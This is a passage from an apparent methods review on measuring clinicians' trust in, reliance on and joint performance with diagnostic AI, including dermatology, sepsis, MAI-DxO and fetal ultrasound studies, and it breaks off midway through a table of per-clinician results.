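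After seeing each AI suggestion, clinicians rated how much they agreed with it and how much they trusted it. They gave their own diagnosis only if they disagreed. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) adds results on mental demand and stress, which the clinicians rated once after each system. An asterisk in the table marks a statistically significant difference from the system that showed only a diagnosis.

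| What the system showed | Trust | Accuracy | Mental demand | Stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 3.03 | 73.6% | 1.71 | 1.07 |
| Probability of each diagnosis added | 2.98 | 74.1% | 1.68 | 1.29 |
| Tumour location added | 3.09 | 66.3%* | 1.54 | 1.46* |
| Areas of high and low confidence added | 2.89 | 66.8%* | 1.61 | 1.29 |

Trust did not change significantly, but accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower with both systems that showed the tumour's location, though still higher than without AI. Clinicians took longer with the most detailed system and found it harder to understand, but they did not rate the task as more mentally demanding.

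Because the order was fixed, fatigue or harder images could also explain the lower accuracy. But the experiment shows that trust ratings can stay almost level while accuracy falls.

Ratings of trust and agreement correlated at 0.85. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that trust depends heavily on whether the AI's suggestion matches the clinician's own view. The clinicians may also have treated the two similar questions as one. Either way, the trust rating added little information beyond the agreement rating, and it would probably rise on any set of images where the AI and the clinician agreed.

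Rezaeian and colleagues also report that clinicians' trust rose by 0.75 to 0.94 points on a five-point scale after they used the systems. But the clinicians first answered a question about AI in oncology or radiology in general and later rated individual suggestions, so the difference may come from the change of question.

In the 2025 paper, trust was 0.16 points lower when the AI displayed confidence below 90% than when it displayed no confidence level (p = 0.023). According to the abstract, high confidence "substantially increased trust", but the increase was only 0.10 points and was not significant (p = 0.17). The only system without a confidence level showed just a diagnosis and always came first, so these comparisons also reflect the order of the systems.

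### Behaviour as a substitute for trust

Some researchers infer trust from behaviour instead of asking about it. Rong, Castner and colleagues (2022), in *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System*, did both with five clinicians, who each viewed six chest X-rays. The clinicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis 46.4% of the time, which the researchers called "observed trust". Their self-reported trust, based on statements such as "This AI model functioned well", was 3.2 out of 5. The low agreement could mean that the clinicians distrusted the AI or that they read the X-rays differently.

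How quickly a doctor accepts a suggestion is just as ambiguous a measure of trust. A doctor who accepts within two seconds may trust the AI, have already reached the same diagnosis, or be in a hurry to finish work. Speed can also stay the same when decisions change. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found that intensive care doctors took about 80 seconds per case with or without AI advice, although the advice changed the doses they prescribed.

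Decision speed is a better indicator of trust when the clinician's first answer differed from the AI's, because accepting the suggestion then requires a change of mind. But clinicians need time to read an explanation, so a slower decision does not necessarily mean that they trust the AI less.

Eye tracking shows what clinicians look at, but a long look at an explanation can indicate either interest or suspicion. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, physicians assessed six simulated sepsis patients in a mock intensive care unit, where an experimenter played the nurse. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. This setting is much more realistic than an online survey.

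Srinivasan and Thomason tested whether behaviour reveals trust. They used several simple rules and trained models to predict participants' trust ratings from features of their interactions with the AI. None of the methods could reliably identify when trust was high or low. Researchers should therefore report behaviour as reliance, not as trust.

### Confidence and its calibration

Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often a person is right. A clinician who is 80% confident in each of 50 diagnoses should be right on about 40 of them. If only 30 are right, the clinician is overconfident.

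In the invented example below, a clinician judges 100 cases with the AI's prediction, then revises the answers after seeing the explanations.

| What the clinician has seen | Stated confidence | Cases | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0 points |
| Prediction | 80% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 0 points |
| Prediction and explanation | 60% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 0 points |
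| Prediction and explanation | 90% | 80 | 60 | 75% | 15 points |

Accuracy is 72% at both stages, but average confidence rises from 72% to 84%. The usual summary, called the expected calibration error, is the average gap weighted by the number of cases. It is zero before the explanations and rises to:

(20 × 0 + 80 × 15) / 100 = 12 percentage points

The students in the puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues also became more confident after the explanation without becoming more accurate. But they rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 doesn't correspond to a specific chance of being right. Researchers who want to measure calibration should ask for a percentage.

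As well as measuring calibration, researchers should compare a clinician's average confidence in right and wrong answers. A clinician who gives 72% confidence for every case and is right on 72% of them is perfectly calibrated, but the ratings cannot be used to identify which diagnoses need a second opinion. In the example, after seeing the explanations, the clinician is almost as confident when wrong (81% on average) as when right (85%).

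Most studies have too few cases per clinician to estimate calibration well at each level of confidence. Pooling clinicians gives more stable estimates, but overconfident and underconfident clinicians can cancel each other out. Reporting each clinician's average confidence minus their accuracy helps reveal this.

The AI's displayed confidence can also be badly calibrated. Srinivasan and Thomason simulated two AIs whose displayed confidence was spread evenly between 50% and 95%. One was right in 71% of cases, close to its average confidence, but the other was right in only 64%. A clinician who believed the second AI's figures would become overconfident through no fault of their own.

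### How well trust predicts reliance

Küper and colleagues provide some of the most detailed evidence on whether trust predicts reliance among clinicians. They asked 223 dermatologists, with an average of 15.5 years' experience, to rate 24 sets of lesion images on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The dermatologists then saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 sets.

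Accuracy rose by only about 1 percentage point with the AI, from 63.9% to 64.9%, although the AI alone was right in 79% of cases. It rose by about 3 points when the AI was right and fell by about 7 when the AI was wrong. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) was 10.04% (139 of 1,384 decisions), and relative self-reliance (RSR) was 85.6% (487 of 569).

Küper and colleagues conclude that dermatologists could to some extent tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice, because the dermatologists moved slightly further towards the AI's answer when it was right. RAIR and RSR do not support this conclusion, because the dermatologists corrected 10.0% of their mistakes when the AI was right but abandoned 14.4% of their correct answers when it was wrong.

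The scoring rule may explain part of this contradiction. Only answers below 41 counted as benign and only those above 60 as malignant, so answers from 41 to 60 were always wrong. A dermatologist who started at 30 had to move up 31 points to correct a mistake on a malignant lesion, but lost a correct answer on a benign one by moving up just 11. Some dermatologists who lost a correct answer may therefore have become less certain rather than adopted the AI's wrong answer.

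More trusting dermatologists followed both good and bad advice more often, so they corrected more of their mistakes but also gave up more of their correct answers. For each extra point on a five-point trust scale, RAIR was about 5 percentage points higher and RSR about 7 points lower.

Trust was only weakly related to RAIR and RSR. The paper reports that trust explained 24.1% of the variation in RAIR and 21% in RSR, but its test statistics imply about 6% and 4%. It appears to have reported the correlations, 0.24 and 0.21, without squaring them. The same problem affects the 24% that *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* cites.

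Dermatologists who were more inclined to trust technology in general trusted this system more, and those who trusted it more relied on it more. Through this link, each extra point of propensity to trust was associated with an RAIR 2.5 points higher and an RSR 3 points lower. More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and relied on it less. The effect of experience on reliance through trust was small, with 20 years of experience associated with an RAIR about 2 points lower. Experience did not predict accuracy or how much the AI improved it. Enjoying technology, feeling in control of it and enjoying hard thinking did not predict trust or reliance.

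The dermatologists had already used the AI when they answered the trust questions, so trusting it may have led them to follow it, or following it on several lesions may have led them to report more trust. The researchers measured confidence indirectly, by treating slider positions within 20 points of either end as confident, but a dermatologist can be quite sure that a lesion is borderline. By this measure, confident dermatologists moved less towards the AI and kept more of their correct answers.

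Nagendran and colleagues tested a different kind of self-report, how useful clinicians said the explanations were. They asked 86 intensive care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. After four practice cases, each doctor saw 12 more under four conditions: no extra information, the doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or those recommended doses with the five patient features behind them.

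Adding an explanation to the AI's recommendation did not measurably increase its influence on doctors' doses. For the same patients, the recommendation alone shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour from those chosen by doctors with no extra information. With the explanation, the shift was 85 ml per hour. The shift in vasopressor dose was the same with and without the explanation.

After the experiment, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. These ratings did not correlate with how closely their prescriptions matched the AI's explained recommendations. The doctors' attitudes to AI before the experiment were also almost unrelated to how closely they followed the AI. Nagendran and colleagues conclude that self-reports may not be a valid way to assess explanations with clinical experts.

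The finding is a good reason not to treat "I found it useful" as evidence of influence, but the test was not strong. The explanations had no extra effect on average, so there was little influence for the ratings to correlate with. Each doctor gave one rating after seeing only a few explanations, and most ratings were low. The comparison also used the distance between the final dose and the AI's, which measures agreement rather than influence.

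### Interpreting trust scores and when to collect them

A trust score can show whether clinicians feel differently about two versions of a system if the questions are worded the same way and the cases are similar. It may also help predict whether they will want to use the system. It cannot replace measures of reliance or accuracy, and a higher score is an improvement only if clinicians previously trusted the system too little.

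Ordinary trust scales make it hard to judge whether clinicians trust an AI too much or too little, because a rating of 5 out of 7 does not correspond to any level of performance. Researchers can also ask, "Out of 100 cases like these, how many do you think the AI would get right?" If clinicians answer 90 and the AI gets 79 right, they expect too much of it. If their answer drops to 80 after they see an explanation, their expectations have become more accurate, even though their trust may have fallen. This question measures only trust in the AI's accuracy, so researchers should use it alongside a full trust scale.

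Researchers should measure propensity to trust technology before the first case, so that experience with the AI cannot affect the score. They should collect a confidence rating with every answer, as in the three-stage protocol described earlier, because clinicians may not remember later how sure they were.

Researchers should measure trust in the system after training and again after each stage, using the same questions each time. They can use the three-item scale for repeated measurements and the 12-item scale after the main stages. Clinicians should answer before they learn how many cases they or the AI got right, unless they would receive this feedback in clinical practice.

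Asking clinicians to rate their trust in every output may make them examine the advice more carefully than usual. Researchers who need these ratings can collect them on a random half of the cases and check whether reliance differs between the two halves. Questions about how helpful the explanations were should come last, because they reveal what the study is testing.

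## Measuring how clinician and AI perform together

A clinician can trust an AI, follow it mostly when it is right, and still make worse decisions than the AI would have made alone. Measures of trust and reliance do not reveal this because they describe only how the clinician responds to advice. To find out whether combining clinician and AI is worthwhile, researchers also need to know how well each performs alone.

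### Four results from the same cases

A full study produces four accuracy figures.

| Who decides | Compare with | What the difference shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | AI alone | Which of them is better at the task |
| Clinician with prediction | Clinician alone | What the prediction adds |
| Clinician with prediction and explanation | Clinician with prediction | What the explanation adds |
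| Clinician with either kind of help | AI alone | Whether the clinician adds anything to the AI |

The accuracy of the AI alone is the easiest to measure, because the researchers already have its predictions for every case and only have to score them.

A fair comparison tests the clinicians and the AI on the same cases and scores them by the same rules. If the AI gives a probability, researchers should set the cut-off for a positive result in advance, because choosing the best one afterwards overstates the AI's performance. They should also report any difference in the information available to each. If a radiologist has read the patient's history but the model receives only the image, the comparison reflects that difference as well as skill.

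### Complementary performance

Complementary performance means that the clinician and the AI together do better than either does alone. Beating the unaided clinician is a weaker test, because a clinician working with a more accurate AI can pass it by accepting everything the AI suggests.

The doctor in the earlier example of 200 scans was right on 70% of them alone and 79.5% with the AI. That looks like a great success until one recalls that the AI alone was right on 80%. The two tests depend on different counts:

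- The doctor with AI beats the doctor alone if the mistakes corrected outnumber the right answers lost. Here they did, by 24 to 5.
- The doctor with AI beats the AI alone if the doctor's own right answers kept outnumber the AI's right answers refused. Here they did not, by 15 to 16.

Both rules assume that the doctor never changes an answer when the AI agrees with it. The doctor could have scored at most 90% by choosing between their own answer and the AI's, because at least one of the two was right on 180 scans.

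Whether a study finds complementary performance can depend on how many AI errors the researchers include. In an earlier example, clinicians scored 90% when the AI was right and 50% when it was wrong. They averaged 78% with an AI that erred in 30% of cases and 88% with one that erred in 5%. The AI alone would score 70% and 95%, so the clinicians beat it only if it errs in more than one case in six. Researchers who select extra AI errors to measure over-reliance should therefore recalculate the clinicians' and the AI's accuracy at the error rate they expect in practice before judging complementary performance.

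Chance also makes the test slightly too hard when the clinicians and the AI are about equally good. Suppose both would score 80% in the long run. On 100 cases, one of them might score 83% by luck, and a team that is truly a little better than both could score lower than that. Reporting the team's difference from each baseline, with a margin of error, is safer than picking the higher baseline and treating it as exact.

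### Where the test comes from

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) applied this test to research on explanations. They listed eight earlier studies in which people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself, but none showed complementary performance. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In a medical example, people predicted dangerously low blood oxygen. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.66 alone and 0.78 with the AI, while the AI alone scored 0.81.

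Bansal and colleagues suspected that people in these studies had little chance to improve on the AI's answers. If an AI is much more accurate than people, people may also miss most of the cases it gets wrong. They therefore chose tasks and examples on which the AI and an average person were about equally accurate. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. Workers received a small payment for every correct answer. For the reviews, they also earned a bonus if they were right more than 90% of the time. The AI was right 84% of the time, so nobody could earn the bonus by copying it.

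When the workers saw the AI's prediction and its confidence, they achieved complementary performance on all three tasks. On the beer reviews they scored 89%, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Explanations did not raise accuracy further. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its prediction, the score was 88%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Explanations written by a person did no better.

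On the beer reviews and the logic questions, an explanation of the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it whether or not it was right. They did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out in the averages. On the book reviews, however, when the AI was wrong, accuracy was about 5% higher with highlighted words than without. Most of the AI's mistakes there were on reviews that people found easy, so workers may have learned to be wary of it.

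The participants were online workers who learned after every answer whether they had been right, which clinicians rarely do. The experiment is therefore better evidence for how to design a study than for how a doctor would react to an explanation.

### The average over many experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) applied the same test to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To combine results from different tasks, they used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between average scores in standard deviations and corrects for small samples. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, with almost entirely different studies. AI agents searched for the papers, selected them and extracted the numbers.

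| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Team compared with people alone | 0.64 (370 results) | 0.53 (1,955 results) |
| Team compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (370 results) | −0.35 (171 results) |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Two sets of studies, using different kinds of AI, have now found this. The second row of the 2026 analysis is based on much less evidence than the first because few experiments had measured the AI alone. Removing eight outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20, but it remained significant.

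The average combines two opposite results. In the 2024 analysis, teams outperformed both members when people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI when it was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. This is plausible, but a comparison between tasks cannot prove it.

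Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which the AI gave explanations showed larger gains over people alone (p = 0.002). The explanations may not have caused the larger gains, because those experiments may also have used better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues also tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests. Experiments that gave people and the AI separate parts of the task did better on both comparisons, but the same caveats apply.

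Few of these experiments involved clinicians. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model. In the two that used combined scores for diagnosis and management, scores were on average 4.9 percentage points higher with the model. But a new study's result would probably fall anywhere between 32 points worse and 41 points better, a range too wide to be useful to a hospital. In studies that also tested the model alone, clinicians using it did not always outperform it.

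### Physicians who see cited answers

In Chanda, Wies and colleagues' experiment, mentioned earlier for its small number of informative decisions, physicians using the AI did much better than unaided physicians but worse than the AI alone. Their system, CORA, searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook for relevant passages. A language model, Llama-4 Scout, then answers the question from those passages and cites the ones it used. A hospital can run this model on its own computers.

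Forty-six physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with the cited passages and rated whether each passage contained enough information to support that answer. They could then change their own answer. The relevant sentences in the passages were highlighted, and the physicians could not see which guideline or book each passage came from.

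Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. Relative AI reliance (RAIR), the share of mistakes that physicians corrected when the AI was right, was 64.3%. Relative self-reliance (RSR), the share of right answers they kept when the AI was wrong, was 64.6%.

The published counts make it possible to split the gain.

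| First answers | Decisions | Right at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 473 | 467 | −6 |
| Physician wrong, AI right | 171 | 110 | +110 |
| Physician right, AI wrong | 48 | 31 | −17 |
| Both wrong | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 736 | 608 | +87 |

The net gain of 87 decisions is 11.8% of the total. The six losses in the top row are odd, because those physicians changed a correct answer even though the AI had given the same one. These changes may have been slips or second thoughts.

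The accuracy of the AI alone can also be calculated from the counts in the table. It was right in 473 + 171 = 644 decisions, or 87.5%, which is 4.9 points higher than the physicians who used it. Other results in the paper support this figure. For the 192 questions that three physicians rated, Chanda and colleagues report the AI's accuracy separately for answers with and without a supporting citation, and those figures combine to the same 87.5%. They also state that the assisted physicians did not exceed CORA's accuracy.

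A physician who always knew whether to trust their own answer or the AI's would have been right in 692 decisions (94.0%). The physicians were right in 84 fewer. In 61 of those decisions they had rejected a correct answer from the AI, and in 17 they had abandoned their own correct answer when the AI was wrong. Under-reliance therefore led to more wrong decisions than the "false reliance" named in the paper's title.

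The warning comes from what happened when physicians thought the citations supported the AI's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted the AI's right answer (RAIR) | Kept own right answer (RSR) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 112% |
| None supports it | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 126% |

Physicians who saw apparent support followed the AI far more often, whether it was right or wrong. They switched in 77% of cases when the AI was right and in 65% when it was wrong. This is not far from indiscriminate switching, which would make the two rates about equal.

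Rejecting answers that seemed unsupported was not safe either. The AI was right in 50 of those 75 disagreements. By keeping their own answers, the physicians preserved 23 right answers but missed 33 chances to correct wrong ones.

These figures do not show that citations caused the difference, because Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign supportive or unsupportive citations. The physicians judged the support themselves after seeing the AI's answer. Someone already starting to accept that answer may have rated the passages as more supportive, despite instructions to rate support separately from whether the answer was correct. Someone unsure of their first answer may have been more likely both to see support and to switch answers. The RSR figures are also based on 48 decisions, and when the citations seemed supportive, the true RSR could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

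The study had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so it cannot show whether citations helped overall. It also had no group that reconsidered its answers without AI. A second look alone probably did little, since no physician reached the right answer in the 44 decisions where the physician's first answer and CORA's answer were both wrong, although those questions may have been hard. The results also apply only to questions for which the system classified the evidence it found as sufficient, which were under half of the original pool.

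Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle whether the mere appearance of evidence sways physicians. Researchers would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them, or are merely on the same topic, or with no passages at all. If physicians abandoned right answers as often for passages that were only on topic as for supporting ones, the appearance of evidence would be enough to change their minds.

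### When the AI alone is far ahead

CORA was 17 points more accurate than the unaided physicians, but other systems now have a much larger lead. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which language models play a panel of doctors who debate what to ask and which tests to order. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system was right on 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

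In another *Science* study, a reasoning model from OpenAI matched and often outperformed doctors, including on real emergency cases, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026).

The size of the AI's lead depends partly on which physicians it is compared with. In an earlier version of the Microsoft experiment, described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), 21 physicians who could not use search engines or other online sources scored 19.9%. The physicians in the later study, who had reference materials, scored almost twice that, although other differences between the studies may have contributed. Neither figure shows how a hospital would perform, since generalists there would refer many of these patients to specialists. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases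 in simulation* notes that the later study also left out the specialists and teams who usually handle such cases. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparison is one doctor or a whole hospital team.

The reference diagnoses are also uncertain. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that when clinicians checked 71 of the emergency records, they corrected 13 of the diagnoses. But these errors affect both sides of the comparison and seem unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

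The comparison was between the AI and physicians working without it, so it does not measure how well they would perform together. A rough calculation suggests that complementary performance would be hard to achieve. If the physicians' errors on the journal cases are unrelated to the AI's, a physician would be right where the AI is wrong in about 6% of cases, and wrong where the AI is right in about 53%. Even a physician who never gave up a right answer would have to accept the AI's answer in about 89% of the cases where only the AI was right just to equal the AI alone. A physician with the same RSR as those in Chanda and colleagues' study would have to accept about 93%, whereas those physicians accepted 64%. In practice, hard cases tend to be hard for both, so physicians would be right where the AI is wrong even less often than this calculation assumes.

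For a team like this, beating the unaided physician means very little, because almost any use of the AI would achieve it. But complementary performance is not always the right standard either. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that comparing the team with people alone makes sense where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. The AI alone is then not an option that the hospital could choose, and the useful question is how much of the AI's advantage reaches the patient:

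Share of the gap closed = (team − clinician alone) / (AI alone − clinician alone)

For the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study, this is 87 / 123, or 71%. The measure becomes erratic when the clinician and the AI are about equally accurate, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

If a hospital could let the AI decide some cases alone, it also needs to know whether clinicians improve the results when they reject the AI's answer. In Chanda and colleagues' study, among decisions where either the physician or the AI was right but not both, physicians rejected the AI's answer 92 times and were right 31 times. If most rejections are mistakes, asking clinicians to review every answer makes the results worse. The hospital might get better results by having them review only certain kinds of case, and researchers would then have to test that whole way of working against the present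 one.

Accuracy on a written case also leaves out much of what the physician does. In the Microsoft experiments, a language model with the full record answered every question in clinical language, and made up plausible results for tests that the record did not contain. In a clinic, somebody has to get the history from a patient who may be frightened, examine them and notice what they have not mentioned. An AI that worked alone in the study would still need a person to do this in a clinic, and its accuracy would depend on how well that person did it. The experiments did not measure whether treatment was safe or whether patients got better.

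Microsoft plans to test the system's reasoning at a hospital in Boston, with patients who consent to use it alongside their normal care. Researchers will compare its recommendations with doctors' decisions. That will show whether the AI still outperforms doctors when the patients are real, but measuring how doctors perform with the AI would require another group of doctors who see its recommendations before they decide.

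### Time and money

Pairing a clinician with AI may be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy, provided it saves time. So far, the evidence that it does is weak. In the three timing studies that Wang and colleagues combined, clinicians took 0.4 minutes longer with a language model, with a plausible range from 4.2 minutes shorter to 5.0 minutes longer.

Studies that ask clinicians for an answer before showing them the AI's output are poorly suited to measuring time. Clinicians work through the case, then read the output and reconsider, which nearly always takes longer than working alone. To estimate how long the work would take with a finished product, researchers need some cases in which clinicians see the AI's output from the start. They should also measure separately how much time the explanation adds. If an explanation adds 20 seconds to each case and produces one more right answer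 per 100 cases, each extra right answer takes about 33 minutes of clinician time. That may be worthwhile in cancer diagnosis but not in a task where a colleague will catch the error an hour later.

The clinician's time is only part of the cost, because the AI may also recommend more tests. Nori and colleagues charged $300 for each visit and priced every test from an American health system's list. OpenAI's o3 model alone was right in 78.6% of cases, at an average cost of $7,850 per case. One version of MAI-DxO, using the same model, was right in 79.9% of cases at about $2,400, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the large difference in cost.

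### Errors that do unequal harm

The most accurate team may not be the best for patients. In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and missing one cancer is as bad as doing ten needless biopsies.

| Who decides | Cancers missed | Needless biopsies | Accuracy | Harm, in needless biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 25 | 50 | 92.5% | 300 |
| AI alone | 20 | 30 | 95.0% | 230 |
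| Clinician with AI | 10 | 60 | 93.0% | 160 |

The clinician and AI together are less accurate than the AI alone, but they do clearly less harm than either alone. The comparison of harm depends on how much weight a missed cancer gets relative to a needless biopsy. Researchers can report the weight at which the conclusion changes. Here, the team does less harm than the AI alone as long as one missed cancer is worse than three needless biopsies, which few patients would dispute.

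This calculation requires a study that can detect both kinds of error. Nori and colleagues' experiment used journal cases that included no healthy patients, so it could not measure how often the AI would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. Chanda and colleagues counted all exam questions equally, so their results do not show whether the 17 right answers lost to wrong advice mattered more than an average correction.

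Vaccaro and colleagues note that keeping a person involved may be worthwhile even if the AI is more accurate and cheaper on average, as long as the person prevents rare but very serious errors. Ordinary studies are poorly suited to testing this because they may include few or none of these errors. If an AI makes a disastrous mistake in one case in 1,000, a study with 736 different cases has an almost even chance of containing none. To find out whether clinicians would catch such mistakes, researchers have to add them deliberately, measure the share that clinicians stop, and multiply that share by the best available estimate of how often the mistakes occur.

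## A three-stage study of gestational age, and how to analyse clinicians who differ

The ultrasound experiment by Nicolson and colleagues measured performance, reliance, trust and confidence in the same ten clinicians, with and without explanations. Explanations had no significant effect on average error, but the clinicians seemed to respond to them very differently from one another. The published results include each clinician's change in error, so readers can test both findings.

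### The task

The clinicians estimated gestational age, which is how far a pregnancy has advanced. Sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, normally do this by biometry, which means measuring parts of the fetus, such as the head, and comparing the measurements with a growth chart. In *Fetal gestational age estimation using artificial intelligence on non-targeted ultrasound images* (2025), Benson, Walton and colleagues found that biometry was off by an average of 3.4 to 6.1 days between 14 and 36 weeks, depending on the stage of pregnancy.

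In the experiment, nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar judged gestational age by eye from a single image of the fetal head. They were as well qualified as anyone, and seven of them scanned pregnant women every day, but nobody is trained to do this, and Nicolson and colleagues point out that the task has no experts.

Each clinician judged 65 images, spread evenly across gestational ages from 13 to 42 weeks, in three stages at least 24 hours apart. In stage 1 they estimated gestational age, rated their confidence and marked the features they had used. In stage 2 they also saw the model's prediction, and in stage 3 its explanation as well. They learned how to read the explanations from written instructions and a video, which deliberately omitted guidance on how to use them.

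### The prototype model

The model is an adapted version of ProtoPNet, a neural network that classifies an image by comparing parts of it with parts of images from its training. It works in three steps:

1. The network describes the scan as a 7 × 7 grid of patches, with 128 numbers for each patch.
2. It compares every patch with a set of prototypes, which are small parts of training images, and records the best match for each prototype.
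3. It multiplies each match by a weight for each age range and adds up the results. The age range with the highest total is the prediction.

The model chose from 13 age ranges, most of them about two weeks wide, so a typical prediction was "18–20 weeks". If the middle of the range counts as the estimate, a model that always chose the right two-week range would still be off by 3.5 days on average.

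The model began with 65 prototypes, which was too many to show clinicians. Nicolson and colleagues removed the weakest weights, which left 34 prototypes, and showed clinicians the four that contributed most to each prediction. These four accounted for about 79% of the winning score on average. For each prototype, clinicians saw the training image and the new scan, each marked with a heat map and a box. The instructions summarised this reasoning as "this looks like that". For example, if part of the scan looks like part of a 30-week head, the fetus is probably about 30 weeks old.

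Unlike most explanations, these come from the calculation that produced the prediction. But one prototype could count towards several age ranges, which may be why one participant was confused that some explanations related to completely different ages.

The model's mean absolute error (MAE) was 7.7 days on the wider dataset and 9.4 days on the 65 study images, which happened to be harder.

### Results

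The p-values in the table compare stages 2 and 3.

| Measure | Stage 1: scan only | Stage 2: prediction added | Stage 3: explanation added | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days | 0.6 |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice (WoA) | – | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% | 0.3 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 | 0.014 |
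| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 | 0.45 |
| "I distrust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 2.50 | 3.10 | 0.084 |
| Time per image | – | 17.2 s | 19.6 s | 0.66 |

The predictions reduced the clinicians' average error by a third (p = 0.008), but the clinicians would still have done better on average by copying every prediction. They closed 55% of the gap in accuracy between themselves and the model with predictions alone, and 65% with explanations as well. In stage 3, under-reliance on the model was about twice as common as over-reliance.

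Individual clinicians used the model very differently. In both stages, two always gave estimates within its predicted range. Another did so for only 29% of images in stage 2 and 37% in stage 3.

The explanations did not increase trust, and most of the small changes in trust were decreases. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the explanations clashed with how some clinicians judge gestational age, an idea discussed in a later section.

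The evidence that the explanations raised confidence, which looks like their firmest effect, is weaker than the p-value suggests. The paper reports a p-value far below 0.001 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test for the rise between stages 1 and 2. With only ten pairs, that test cannot give a p-value below about 0.002, so the researchers must have compared the 650 individual ratings as if they were independent. Ratings from one person tend to move together. If the changes in each clinician's ratings had a correlation of just 0.1, the 650 pairs would carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. Practice may also have raised confidence, because the stages came in a fixed order.

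Clinicians also became less comfortable with using machine learning to estimate gestational age in their own practice, and their average rating fell from 4.30 to 3.50 out of 5 (p = 0.046). This is weak evidence, because the p-value is just under 0.05 and the question was one of several about attitudes. It is also unclear when the fall happened. The paper says the ratings come from the beginning and end of the study, but the supplement lists a question with the same wording and the same average of 4.30 in the questionnaire after stage 2. The fall coincided with the explanations if the supplement is right, but if the paper is right, using the predictions could equally have caused it.

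### The one-clinician pilot

The full results differ sharply from those of the pilot, in which one clinician judged 64 images (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, *Clinically Validating Explanations for Fetal Brain Ultrasound*, 2022). The clinician's error fell from 23.3 to 9.2 days with the predictions, then by another 0.8 days with the explanations.

That is almost twice the average improvement from predictions in the full study. The pilot used an earlier version of the model and images from the same project as the model's training data, so the predictions may have been better. The clinician may also have tended to accept the model's answer, like the two in the full study who always agreed with it. A pilot with one person cannot show what other clinicians will do, though it can test whether the software works.

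### The explanations' effect, analysed in pairs

The table below lists how much each clinician's MAE changed from stage 2 to stage 3 and summarises what they wrote about the explanations. A negative number is an improvement.

| Clinician | Change in MAE (days) | Comment on the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.1 | Showed where the model was looking and raised trust |
| 1 | −7.1 | Showed where to look, but were sometimes completely off |
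| 2 | −5.9 | Would feel more confident scanning in real time, with a measurement as a guide |
| 3 | −2.8 | Had no real influence |
| 4 | −1.1 | Helped with estimation |
| 5 | −0.2 | Very confusing |
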